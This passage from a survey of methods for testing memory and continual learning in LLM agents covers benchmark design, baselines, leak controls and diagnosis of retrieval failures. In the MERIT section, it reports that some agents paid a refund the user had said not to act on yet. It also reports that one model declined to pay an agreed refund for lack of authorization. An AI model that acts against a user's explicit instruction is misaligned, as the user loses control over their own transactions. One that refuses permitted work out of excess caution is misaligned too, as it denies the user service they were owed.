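The tasks in LifelongAgentBench overlap more by design, because they draw on a limited set of skills. Agents do them one after another and are scored only on success rate. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, its most recent successful attempts as examples. On database tasks, success rose from 19% with no examples to 78% with 64. On command-line tasks, it rose from 43% to 50% with four examples but fell back to 44% with 64. These results show how well an agent uses recent experience, and that more examples can lower its success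 rate. Because the success rate covers only the current task, it doesn't show whether the agent could still do a task from much earlier in the sequence.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls the relations between tasks more directly, by constructing them. In a "compositional" stream, earlier tasks are designed to provide something that later ones can reuse, such as part of a program, a piece of evidence or a way of working. A "naive" stream isn't guaranteed to contain such reusable material. The tasks cover coding, research and reasoning about language.

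Shu and colleagues test agents on a first pass through the stream, a second pass, and held-out tasks. The first pass tests plasticity, meaning how much the agent gains from experience as it goes along. The second tests stability, meaning whether the agent can still do tasks it has met before, and the held-out tasks test generalization. A high score on the second pass may come from copying a saved solution, as with any repeated task.

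The naive streams did little to separate good memory designs from poor ones. If nothing in the sequence is worth reusing, an agent with an excellent memory scores about the same as one with none. The compositional streams separated the designs more clearly, though Shu and colleagues report this for plasticity, not stability. Built-in reuse also complicates a retention test because each reuse is practice. An agent that still has a skill at the end of a compositional stream may have kept it only because it had to use the skill repeatedly.

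### What a completion score leaves out

*Continual Learning Exam* also builds in reuse, with ladders of five assignments that resemble real work. In one ladder, the agent maintains a processor design. It lists which bug fixes affect the company's chips, measures the errors, patches the design, checks its security and reruns the earlier tests on an older chip for a notice to customers. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the 600 assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback.

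That figure depends heavily on the rule that an agent has to pass one assignment to unlock the next. From the published pass rates, it is possible to work out how far the system got in the 120 ladders:

| Assignment | Ladders that reached it | Ladders that passed it | Passed, as a share of those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
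| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| All | 378 | 286 | 76% |

The agent passed about three quarters of the assignments it attempted. It never saw 222 of the 314 assignments counted as failures. A single mistake on a first assignment counts as five failures, regardless of what the agent remembers.

Passing a later assignment doesn't prove retention either. The agent's earlier files and application records stay available throughout a ladder, so it can reread its list of bug fixes instead of remembering it. It never has to repeat an old assignment, so there is no later score to compare with the first one. Every system went through the ladders in the same order, so the results don't show how much the order matters.

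*Continual Learning Exam* recommends a matched run in which the harness returns to its initial state before each ladder. The difference between the two runs would show how much knowledge from earlier ladders helps with later ones, but not how that knowledge fades. The benchmark's format would also allow a retention test, because researchers can start a ladder at any assignment, repeat parts of it and switch between ladders. For example, an agent could pass two assignments about the processor, work through ten other ladders, and then repeat the second assignment.

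### Making the choices for a test

The shop first has to consider how the tasks relate to one another. To predict how well its agent will handle refunds after a normal month, it should draw the other tasks from its own records in their usual proportions. To find out what causes forgetting, it needs to compare task histories of equal length, one made up mostly of tasks that help with refunds, one of tasks that harm refund handling, and one of unrelated tasks, with the same refund tests in each. It should classify the tasks by their measured effects, because warranty claims may look similar to refunds and still make the agent worse at handling them.

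The shop should then run each history in several orders, using the same orders for every agent. If there are only two kinds of work, such as refunds and warranties, it can run both orders, since learning the second kind may harm performance on the first in only one of them. The shop should report the range of scores across orders alongside the average, because an agent that does well in only one order is a risky choice.

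The spacing of probes matters because recent tasks strongly influence the results. If a probe always follows a warranty claim, it measures the effect of that claim more than that of the past month. *PATH-Bench* varies the gap before each probe, so probes are less likely to keep following the same kind of task. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives an extreme example of the influence of recent experience. An agent forecasting furniture sales decided after one round that it had predicted too many king-size bed frames, lowered its forecast, and decided after the next round that it had predicted too few. Testing after every round would have caught both swings, while testing after every second round could have missed them.

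The shop must also decide whether the agent may write to memory during a probe. If it may, the probe becomes rehearsal, because the agent can save its answer and retrieve it at the next probe. Blocking new notes does not always prevent this. In a system such as FadeMem, which weakens unused records, looking up the voucher rule could be enough to keep it strong. In a continuous session, the question and answer also stay in the context window. A strict ban on writing can also distort the result if the agent normally keeps working notes while it solves a task.

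Testing a copy avoids these problems. At the end of a session, the researcher saves the agent's complete state, including its memory store, files, conversation, application data, any record of when it last used each memory, and its weights if it trains them. The researcher runs the probe on the copy, letting the agent read and write as usual, then deletes the copy and lets the original continue unaffected. Froger and colleagues used saved states for training, running eight separate continuations from each one. In a retention test, the same approach gives eight answers to one probe after an identical history. This method does not work where the agent deals with real customers or live websites, because nobody can restore those to an earlier state.

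A researcher can also use copies to measure the rehearsal effect. The researcher keeps one copy that has answered the probe in session 20 and one that has not, gives both the same tasks until session 40, and then tests both. If the copy that answered the probe in session 20 does better, the earlier question helped it remember.

The probe can be written so that it teaches the agent little. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), agents repair faulty programs, grouped into families that need the same kind of repair. In the test tasks, the faulty program already passes the visible examples, so the examples do not reveal the repair. The same hidden tests are run after each decision about updating the memory, so the scores are comparable, and a separate set of tasks tests the memory at the end.

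The number of attempts needed limits how much of this is possible. In PATH-Bench, estimating the relations for one set of tasks took about 214,000 attempts, because there were 14,280 pairs, three models and five runs. Running one agent through one kind of history took at least another 28,000. A shop can avoid most of the attempts needed to estimate relations by comparing kinds of work instead of single tasks, since five kinds make only 20 ordered pairs.

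Long assignments are expensive. The best system's run on *Continual Learning Exam* cost about $721 and took 59 hours, so running the ladders in three different orders, plus a matched run with resets, would cost roughly $2,900. One reset run is enough because an agent that starts every ladder afresh cannot be affected by earlier ladders. Dropping probes would save little, since they make up only about a tenth of the attempts in PATH-Bench. A researcher short of money would do better to shorten the history or compare fewer agents.

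## Ruling out sources of the answer other than memory

When the shop's agent correctly replies "60 euros" in session 40, it may have used its notes on session 2 or one of six other routes, each of which needs its own control:

| Other route | In the shop | Control |
|---|---|---|
| History still in the context window | The harness never cleared the text of session 2 | Ask in a fresh session and log everything the model reads |
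| Knowledge from pretraining | The model knows that shops often refund the full price of a broken lamp | Ask the same model without any history, and use invented facts |
| A guess | The agent picks a round sum | Use amounts that are hard to guess, and ask about refunds that never existed |
| A clue in the question | "Where are my 60 euros?" | Search the question for the answer |
| A trace in files or databases | The order system lists a payment of 60 euros | Search everything the agent's tools can reach, and reset it before the test |
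| A later restatement | The customer repeats the amount in session 30 | Search the later sessions, and count the lag from the last mention |

Two baselines help show whether an answer came from memory. The no-memory baseline gives the same agent the same probe without any of the earlier history. If the agent still answers correctly, it must have used pretraining, a guess, a clue in the question or a trace in a file. The full-history baseline gives the same model the whole earlier history in its context window, which shows how well the model answers when it doesn't have to store or look up anything.

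The no-memory baseline removes the history, so the score falls whether the agent relied on its notes, on old text still in the context window or on what the customer repeated in session 30. To detect the last two, researchers have to check the log of what the model read.

### When the whole history fits in the context window

Leftover text is a particular concern with three widely used benchmarks of conversational memory. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of conversations between two simulated people that average 600 turns over up to 32 sessions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 questions for *LongMemEval* and hid the evidence for each in a long chat history between a user and an assistant. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, which has 100 generated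 conversations with 20 questions about each.

Most of these histories now fit in a single context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists an input limit of 922,000 tokens for that model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a context window of 1 million tokens.

| Benchmark | Tokens of history | Fits in these windows? |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000 on average | Yes, more than fifty times over |
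| LongMemEval-S (short version) | About 115,000 | Yes |
| LongMemEval-M (long version) | About 1.5 million | No |
| BEAM, two shorter lengths | 100,000 and 500,000 | Yes |
| BEAM, third length | 1 million | Borderline |
| BEAM, longest | 10 million | No |

If the harness gives the model an entire LoCoMo or LongMemEval-S history, the score measures how well the model finds and combines information in a long text, not whether the agent can store a fact and retrieve it later. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) therefore calls LongMemEval-S more a test of the context window than of memory. It cites results from the company Mastra, where GPT-4o scored 60.2% when it read the whole history and 84.2% with a memory system that compressed it.

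The example only partly supports the argument. The history nearly filled GPT-4o's 128,000-token window, so compression may have helped mainly by shortening the text. But the same model gained 24 points, so the memory system clearly affected the result. However, the benchmark cannot force an agent to use such a system.

The objection also has a good reply, which is that reading a long history is a legitimate way to remember. A customer asking about a refund doesn't care how the agent finds the answer. Wu and colleagues list reading the history as one of three approaches to long-term memory, alongside compressing it and building memory modules into the model. The harness still has to save the transcript between sessions and put it back in the context window, so even this approach uses external memory.

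A claim about memory should therefore state how the agent got its answers. It is fair to say that an agent "answered 80% of questions by rereading a saved history of 115,000 tokens", but not that it "has 80% long-term retention", because rereading takes more compute with every session and stops working once the history exceeds the context window.

Rereading a short history can also work better than relying on stored notes. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people chat with two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, over three to six sessions and then ask 97 questions, each in a new session. GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when it read the complete history. ChatGPT, using the same model but relying on its own stored notes, answered 57.7% correctly, and Coze answered 33.0%. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chat went on, while Coze often failed to record things the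 user had mentioned in passing.

Reading became harder with longer histories. On LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when it saw only the sessions with the evidence and 60.6% when it saw everything. Newer models may lose less accuracy, but the comparison is still useful because the evidence-only run shows whether the questions are answerable at all, and the full-history run shows how much the surrounding text lowers accuracy. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* reported full-history runs on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, alongside results for plain retrieval and several memory systems.

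### Guesses, clues and questions without an answer

A common control for guessing is to ask about something that never came up. LongMemEval has 30 such questions. One asks how many fish are in the user's 30-gallon tank, when the user has mentioned only 10- and 20-gallon tanks. An agent that gives a number is guessing or has confused the tanks.

Researchers often leave out adversarial questions, which are the ones most likely to expose an agent that always produces a plausible answer. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, but *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) and *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) both test on the usual 1,540, which exclude the 446 adversarial ones, more than a fifth of the total. Some of the remaining questions require common sense or world knowledge, so pretraining can help an agent answer them.

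BEAM shows again why unanswerable questions should have their own score. None of the tested models could read 10 million tokens, so Tavakoli and colleagues gave each one as much of the most recent conversation as would fit. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 7.5 out of 100 for extracting information and 75 for declining to answer when the conversation held no answer. Its overall score, an average over ten abilities, was 12.2, of which declining to answer contributed 7.5. The model never saw most of the history, so the run was also not a true full-history baseline.

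A question can help the agent find the answer without containing it. LongMemEval's histories consist mostly of unrelated chats, chosen so that they don't conflict with the evidence, so a later session is unlikely to restate or contradict the answer. But Tavakoli and colleagues object that joining unrelated sessions makes them easy to tell apart. If only one session in fifty mentions a commute, the agent can use the topic alone to find the session that answers a question about the user's commute. In the shop example, the broken lamp would be easy to find if the customer had never complained about anything else, so the history should include other lamps and other refunds.

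### A benchmark that leaves no other route

*When Does Memory Help?* does more to rule out sources other than memory than these conversational benchmarks do. In it, Mishra and Mishra introduce MERIT, which tests whether an agent takes the right action, not just whether it gives the right answer. The agent works with a simulated user and software tools in customer support, computer operations or personal assistance. The support tasks include partial refunds that the agent agreed to earlier, much like the one for the broken lamp.

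Each sequence has four to six sessions. In one of them, the user states a fact, such as an agreed refund amount, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. A later session may change the fact. In the test session, the agent has to act on the fact, for example by refunding the right amount, although nothing in that session gives the amount. Other sessions contain tasks that need no earlier information.

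Before a test runs, an automatic leak check searches the text of the test session and the database's initial contents for the required value. Every value is also unique within its sequence, so an agent cannot succeed by reusing a number from a different task.

The leak check does not cover changes that the agent makes to the database. In early runs, some agents paid the refund as soon as the user mentioned it. The database then already showed the correct payment when the test session began, so the agent got credit without acting. Mishra and Mishra therefore count a success only if the required change happens during the test session. Over 9,940 sessions, 22 tests began with the change already in place, and all 22 now count as failures. Some of those agents may have remembered the refund, but 22 cases are too few to affect the results much.

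Without memory, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 0% of the tasks that depended on earlier facts, in every domain and at every level of difficulty. It succeeded on 83% to 100% of the independent tasks, so it could use the tools and lacked only the facts. In later runs with more models, the success rate without memory was at most 5% on tasks with changed facts, so almost any success above that level must come from the history. On tasks that needed one unchanged fact, adding memory raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate to between 55% and 100%.

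Facts that changed along the way were harder. The table gives success rates in percent for customer support, computer operations and personal assistance, in that order. GPT-4.1-mini's figures are averages over three runs.

| Memory | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of similar past text | 90 / 95 / 30 | 70 / 45 / 60 | 70 / 38 / 37 |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 90 / 100 | 98 / 80 / 100 |
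| List of facts, with old values overwritten | 100 / 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 93 / 90 / 90 |
| Full history | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Retrieval returns both the old and the new value without showing which is current, so success depends on how the model resolves the conflict. Rewriting a summary or overwriting a fact removes the conflict before the model sees it. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern in customer support, where it scored 75% with retrieval and 100% with each of the summary, the list of facts and the full history.

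Agents also failed to use facts they had received. In the first round of tests with this kind of retrieval, GPT-4.1-mini received the correct, updated value in 55 test sessions but used it in only 30, a failure rate of 45%. An automatic check counted the value as used only if it appeared exactly in the agent's commands. A human reviewer agreed with this check in 93 of 100 cases, and in the other seven the agent had used the value in a different format. The true failure rate may therefore be somewhat lower.

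Claude Opus 4.8 had a different problem in the full-history baseline. Even with the complete history, it succeeded only 75% of the time in customer support. It quoted the right amount but declined to pay, because the only evidence that anyone had authorized the new refund was its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. This may be sensible caution, and it isn't forgetting. Mishra and Mishra recommend comparing each model's score with its own full-history score, so that such caution isn't mistaken for poor memory.

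MERIT is much better at showing that an answer came from the history than at showing how long an agent can retain it. Its sequences have at most six sessions, so the lag is never more than five, compared with 38 in the shop. The same controls would work with a longer history, although each added session could also leak the value.

### Measuring gain over the same system without history

MERIT can push the no-memory score to nearly zero because its facts are arbitrary. Skills are different, since an agent can usually do part of a task with no experience at all. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues therefore measure how much better a system does with its history than without it:

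gain = average reward with history − average reward without history

normalized gain = gain ÷ (maximum reward − average reward without history)

The second formula divides the gain by the room for improvement. A system that goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 has gained 30 of a possible 60 points, or 50%. One that goes from 80 to 90 has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, which is also 50%.

In one of the benchmark's six tasks, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The fewer queries the agent needs for a correct answer, the higher its reward. An agent that remembers these quirks can often answer with one query, while an agent without history has to rediscover them each time. Because Asawa and colleagues made up the quirks, pretraining helps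 little.

They compared systems that keep the whole conversation in the context window with several that manage their memory. The table shows the results, in percent, for the two models they tested most widely. The reward column uses the same scale for every system, where GPT-5.4 without history scores zero.

| Model | System | Normalized gain | Normalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4 | 22.3 |
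| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code (coding agent that compacts its history) | 23.9 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad kept by the model | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 (short extracted facts) | 20.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex (coding agent that compacts its history) | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE (a growing playbook of lessons) | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad kept by the model | 7.8 | 8.0 |

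Full context had the highest gain and reward overall, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, however, Mem0's gain was practically the same as full context's, which had a margin of error of about 9 points. The result also comes from sequences of 12 to 120 short problems and might not hold for a history too long to keep in context.

A system can have a high gain because it does poorly without its history. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a gain of 18.2% but a reward of only 3.5%. In the database task, the agent without history often scored zero, so avoiding complete failures accounted for much of the gain. For someone choosing a system, the reward matters at least as much as the gain.

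Researchers also cannot tell from gain which part of the history helped. In the sales forecasting task, the agent's working folder carries over from one problem to the next, so the agent can reuse a program or a trained forecasting model. A system could therefore show a large gain without retrieving anything from its memory store. To separate the effects of the folder and the memory store, a researcher could rerun the task once with only the folder emptied and once with only the memory store emptied.

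Gain also doesn't separate old knowledge from recent knowledge. Asawa and colleagues therefore measure gain separately on the first problem after the environment changes, when the agent has to rely on what it learned before the change, and on the problems that follow. ACE and full-context GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on those first problems, so they were mostly learning from the few most recent problems. Gain on the first problem is still not quite a measure of retention, because it tests whether old lessons transfer to new conditions.

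The poker task comes closer to a retention test. The agent plays 20 hands against an opponent who calls every bet, then 30 against an aggressive one, then ten more against the first. Comparing its gain over those last ten hands with its gain near the end of the first 20 would show how much it had retained about the first opponent.

### Separating memory from what the model already knew

The no-memory baseline is also the simplest test for knowledge from pretraining. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles without supplying the documents. GPT-4o gave exactly the right answer 41% of the time on HotpotQA, 35% on 2WikiMQA and 27% on MuSiQue. HotpotQA is one of the tasks in Qiu and colleagues' run, where GPT-4o-mini scored 38% with no memory. An agent could therefore answer more than a third of such a test correctly without storing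 anything.

When models answer correctly without the agent's history, Fang, Sun and colleagues call it leakage, meaning that the models memorized the test material in training. Some of these answers may instead come from ordinary knowledge of famous people and places, or from luck. The distinction hardly matters for a memory test, since none of these answers come from the agent's history.

Another test kept the documents but changed the questions so that the original answer would be wrong. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the changed HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o to 18%. Rewording questions without changing their meaning gave less consistent results. On 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, but Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. A drop after rewording is therefore weak evidence of memorization.

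One remedy is to rewrite the evidence so that it contradicts what the model knows. After this change to HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 30%. The method has the same weakness as the invented updates in MemoryAgentBench, which also contradict what the model learned in training.

Replacing the names and numbers with invented ones avoids most of that conflict. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions and made ten fictitious versions of each text, with invented people, places, dates and amounts. Rules kept the logic intact. For example, the numbers of dead and injured still added up to the total number of casualties.

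All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, but only 1.0 to 3.2% of the wrong answers repeated the real-world fact. The models seem to have reasoned better about familiar material rather than recited the original answers.

Subtracting the no-memory score doesn't remove the effect of prior knowledge on a memory test. A model might be unable to answer a question about the Apollo program without the text, but still handle the text better because it knows the subject. An agent's memory for famous facts could therefore look better than its memory for a customer's refund, even if the no-memory score is zero for both.

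It is better to invent the whole customer history than to replace only part of it. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced half the names and numbers, accuracy was generally lower than when they replaced all of them, probably because the remaining real names brought back conflicting knowledge. If the shop has to use real products, it can run the test once with familiar brands and once with invented ones, and compare the retention scores.

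### Calculating how much memory contributed

With both baselines, a researcher can work out how much of a score memory accounts for. Suppose the shop asks its agent 100 questions about old orders and gets these invented results:

| Version of the agent | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No memory | 22% |
| Memory system | 74% |
| Full history in the context window | 81% |

Memory adds 74 − 22 = 52 points. Full history adds 81 − 22 = 59, so the memory system supplies 52 of an available 59 points, or 88%. The formula is

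share supplied by memory = (memory − no memory) ÷ (full history − no memory)

Normalized gain, as in *Continual Learning Bench*, uses a perfect score as the upper limit, so it would be 52 ÷ 78 = 67%. The 88% instead compares the memory system with rereading everything.

The shop might close the 7-point gap between the memory system and the full history with better storage or retrieval. The 19% of questions that the model gets wrong even with the full history need a different explanation, such as poor reasoning or a faulty question.

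A model can score higher with a few well-chosen excerpts than with the full history. On BEAM's shortest conversations, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 24.2 when it read everything and 28.0 when it read only the five most relevant exchanges. The share can therefore exceed 100%. If the full-history score is barely above the no-memory score, the share becomes unstable and the shop should report only the raw scores.

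The averages can also hide losses. The shop should compare the runs question by question, because the 22 questions that the agent answered correctly without memory may not all be among the 74 it answered correctly with memory. If memory made it miss four of the 22, then memory accounts for 56 correct answers and four errors.

The comparison depends on what the no-memory version can access. If the shop empties the agent's notes but leaves the order system in place, the 22% includes refunds that the agent looked up. If the shop also empties the order system, those answers move into the 52 points and are wrongly attributed to memory. The safest choice is to make both versions identical except for the memory store.

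### Swapping the memory and editing one fact

Emptying an agent's memory store may change its behavior for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. The agent may decline to answer because it has no notes, when it would otherwise have guessed correctly. The no-memory score would then be too low and would overstate memory's contribution.

Giving the agent another user's memory avoids this problem. Suppose the shop owes one simulated customer 60 euros for a lamp and another 45 euros for a chair. The researcher replaces the first customer's stored history with the second's, changes the name and product to match the first customer's, and asks the first customer's question. The agent is using the stored history if it answers "45 euros", but it got the amount from somewhere else if it still answers "60 euros".

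Swapping in another customer's memory can also separate what the agent knows about this customer from what it has learned about the job. Both customers' records may contain generally useful information, such as where to look up an order. If the agent scores 74% with the right memory, 30% with the other customer's and 22% with none, up to 8 points of the 52-point gain from memory may come from this general knowledge. The researcher should separately count answers that match the other customer's facts, since these errors can lower the swapped-memory score, even below the score with no memory.

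Swapping also works for memories stored in a model's weights. A researcher could load the weights that *Route to Remember* adds for one user, then ask the model another user's questions.

Editing a single fact is more precise. The researcher copies the agent's saved state, changes "60 euros" to "47 euros" in the stored record, and asks how much the shop owes. The odd amount makes a lucky match unlikely. The possible replies suggest different sources:

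| Reply after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "47 euros" | The agent used the edited record |
| "60 euros" | It used another copy, old text in the window, a trace in a database or a clue |
| Anything else | It failed to find the record, noticed a conflict or guessed |

A single edit is weak evidence because the agent's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the agent answers questions about 50 facts and gets 40 right, and the researcher then edits all 50 in its memory. When asked again, the agent gives the new value for 34 of those 40 facts, the old value for four and something else for two. The researcher can trace 85% of the correct answers to the edited records and should look for another source of the four that didn't change. The researcher should also ask an unedited copy of the agent the same questions, to measure how often it gives the new values anyway.

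MERIT came close to running an edit test when it injected stale records into its hybrid memory system (a fact list combined with retrieval). At an injection rate of 30%, the system's success in customer support fell by 25 points. The agent was clearly relying on its records, but the drop doesn't show whether it acted on the false values or was merely confused by them. An edit test therefore has to record which value the agent used.

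An edited record may also contradict other evidence. If the refund is 47 euros in the notes but 60 in an old summary, a careful agent might ask which is right. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, asked for confirmation of a changed refund. The researcher can test further by editing one copy at a time, starting with the notes, then the summary, then any restatement from a later session. If the answer changes only after an edit to the order system, the agent looked the refund up there and didn't need to remember it.

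## Telling whether a fact was lost, not retrieved or not used

Editing an agent's records can show where a correct answer came from, but a wrong answer needs different checks. Suppose the customer with the broken lamp asks about the refund in session 40, the refund hasn't changed since session 2, and the agent replies, "I can't find the amount of your refund." This apparent forgetting could have several causes. The agent may never have written down the 60 euros, a later update may have removed the figure, the harness may have failed to retrieve it, or the model may have failed to use it when it was in the context window.

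Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, divide an agent's use of memory into writing, updating, retrieving and answering. They call a stage faulty if its input contains the needed fact and its output does not, and they attribute a failure to the earliest faulty stage. They studied 467 wrong answers from an agent that remembers conversations with images. For each wrong answer, they replaced the output of each stage with a correct version and checked whether the agent then answered correctly. They traced 394 of the failures to a stage, of which 34% were in retrieval, 18% in writing, 10% in updating and 38% in answering. They could not attribute the other 73 to any stage.

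### A check for each stage

To find out whether the store contains the 60 euros, a researcher should print the whole store instead of relying on the agent's search. *MemAudit* (2026) compared such a printout with normal retrieval and found that the search often misses evidence that is in the store. If the fact is missing from the printout, a single printout doesn't show whether the agent never wrote it or later deleted it. Either can happen in the memory system Mem0, which *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes as first extracting facts from a conversation and then deciding whether to add, update or delete records. To tell which happened, the researcher needs a copy of the store from just after session 2 and another from after each later session.

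The next check is to read the text that the model received. Checking the retriever's output is not enough, because the harness may not pass it on. *EdgeMem* (2026) reports that MemGAS's published code retrieves evidence but never uses it to write the answer. The text also has to include the needed detail, not just cover the right topic. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a woman writes postcards to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. The agent retrieved a record that she writes them "during certain visits to places", so it could not tell whether she would write one from a resort.

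Storing a fact poorly can also cause a retrieval failure. *Memory Tax* (2026) describes facts that stay in the store but rank low in a search because the system split them across several records, placed them deep in a long profile or reworded them. If the shop's agent puts "broken lamp" in one note and "60 euros" in another, a search for the lamp may miss the amount.

The last check is to give the model the correct evidence and ask again. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) did this in two steps for 722 cases in which an agent using Mem0 knew a user's preference but did not act on it. It first supplied the original conversation excerpt, then a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If the excerpt was enough, retrieval had failed. If only the plain statement helped, the model had not understood the excerpt. If neither helped, the model could not apply the preference.

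Zhu and colleagues compare three versions of the agent across a whole set of questions. Suppose the shop's agent scores 55% as it normally runs, 70% with perfect retrieval from its own store, and 92% with the original passages from the history. Retrieval failures account for 15 of the points lost, failures in writing and updating for 22, and failures to use the evidence for the last 8. Perfect retrieval and the original passages both include competing values, such as other customers' refunds, so the model still has to pick the right one.

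A researcher should also repeat the question with nothing changed, because a wrong answer can become right by chance. When Jiang and colleagues planted errors in an agent's memory, 267 correct answers became wrong. Restoring the missing fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55 changed by chance or also became wrong after a harmless edit, and the remaining three stayed wrong.

### MemTrace's reached but unsolved questions

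Long and colleagues, who found that MemTrace scores fell as histories grew, also investigated why the systems failed. They first gave GPT-4o-mini the correct evidence for 120 questions, including 40 that all 13 systems had failed, to check that the hardest questions were answerable. The model answered 80 to 85% correctly, depending on question type.

They then used a simple retriever, based on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, to search for the session containing the evidence for each of 300 questions. It missed the right session for 21 questions and found it for 279. The original answers were right for 59 of those 279 and wrong for 220. Long and colleagues repeated the comparison for all 13 systems, which failed between 69% and 88% of the 279 questions. When they supplied the correct evidence for each system's failures, accuracy rose to between 80% and 84%. They concluded that the main bottleneck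 is using evidence, not retrieving it, because failed questions for which the retriever had found the right session outnumbered the questions for which it missed the session by about ten to one.

The conclusion is stronger than the test supports. "Reached" means only that one separate retriever found the right session; the tested system may not have put the right sentence in front of the model. Mem0, for example, failed 234 of the 279 questions. In a test described below, which used the conversations from which MemTrace drew its facts, Mem0 stored only 43% of the facts it should have. Many of its 234 failures may therefore involve facts it never stored. Long and colleagues themselves call finding the right session a weak precondition and warn that the tenfold ratio depends on the retriever.

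Supplying clean evidence also does more than help the model use a fact. It removes all the other retrieved text, so the model no longer has to find the relevant sentence or choose between an old value and a new one. The swap experiment with FactConsolidation showed that a single obsolete statement can mislead a model. The comparison also starts from 0% because it includes only questions the system had failed, some of which it might have answered correctly on a second attempt with no new evidence.

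A fairer test of whether a model uses retrieved facts keeps the retrieved text the same and changes only the model. Long and colleagues did this for questions with a false premise. When Gemini-3-Flash replaced GPT-4o-mini, Mem0's score rose from 14.6% to 59.8%. For 32 of the 40 such questions they examined for one user, Mem0's top three results included a highly relevant record, so the model clearly failed to use what it had. But with HippoRAG-v2, the same change of model lowered the score from 80.2% to 69.9%, so a model's ability to use evidence may depend on how the evidence is presented.

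Other studies disagree about how often use is the problem. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, judged what each tested system had itself retrieved. They combined three ways of storing LoCoMo's conversations with three ways of searching them. Retrieval failures affected 11 to 46% of all questions, and failures to use relevant evidence only 4 to 8%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents defer too much to their memories, also checked each system's own retrieval. The table compares the share of wrong answers that each study attributes to the stage after retrieval, partly calculated from published figures:

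| Study | When the evidence counted as available | Share of failures after retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | A separate retriever found the right session | At least 91% |
| *MemSyco-Bench* | The tested system retrieved the required memory | 61–62% for three systems |
| Jiang and colleagues | Replacing stages showed that the fault lay in answering | 38% |
| Yuan and colleagues | The tested system retrieved at least one relevant record | 8–33% |

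The studies used different tasks and models, so differences in definition may not explain the whole range. Yuan and colleagues also count facts that the agent never stored as retrieval failures. For the same search method, retrieval failures rose from 15.8% with raw text to 21.2% with extracted facts, and some of that increase probably comes from details lost in extraction.

Even systems doing the same task can have different bottlenecks. When a memory conflicted with other evidence in MemSyco-Bench, 74% of A-Mem's errors came after successful retrieval, while 96% of LightMem's were retrieval failures. Diagnosing each system therefore makes more sense than looking for a general bottleneck.

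### Facts that do not resemble the question

InMind, a benchmark introduced in *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), provides a clear case of retrieval failure. In one task, a user mentions a tree nut allergy in the ninth of 47 sessions. After the last session, the agent gets a direct question about the allergy and an indirect one, a request for a macaron recipe. Standard macarons contain almond flour, so a good answer to the indirect question has to include a warning.

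The benchmark has 125 such tasks. For the indirect question, an LLM judge first decides whether the fact was in the text that the model received, without seeing the answer. A separate judgment covers whether the answer applied the fact. The table shows some of the results in percent, with the better of two embedding models (which turn text into numbers for the search) where the system used one:

| System | Direct question correct | Fact in context for indirect question | Fact applied |
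|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, given the fact | – | 100.0 | 84.0 |
| Plain retrieval | 97.6 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| A-Mem | 100.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| MemoryOS | 96.8 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| Mem0 | 76.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Short profile, always in context | 98.4 | – | 68.8 |

The facts were mostly in the store, and GPT-5-mini could usually apply them, but the search rarely retrieved them. A search for "macarons" does not find "tree nut allergy" because the connection depends on knowing that macarons contain almonds. The profile avoids this problem because the model is given the whole file before it answers. The profile also benefited from its update instructions, which were to keep facts that would change the agent's advice.

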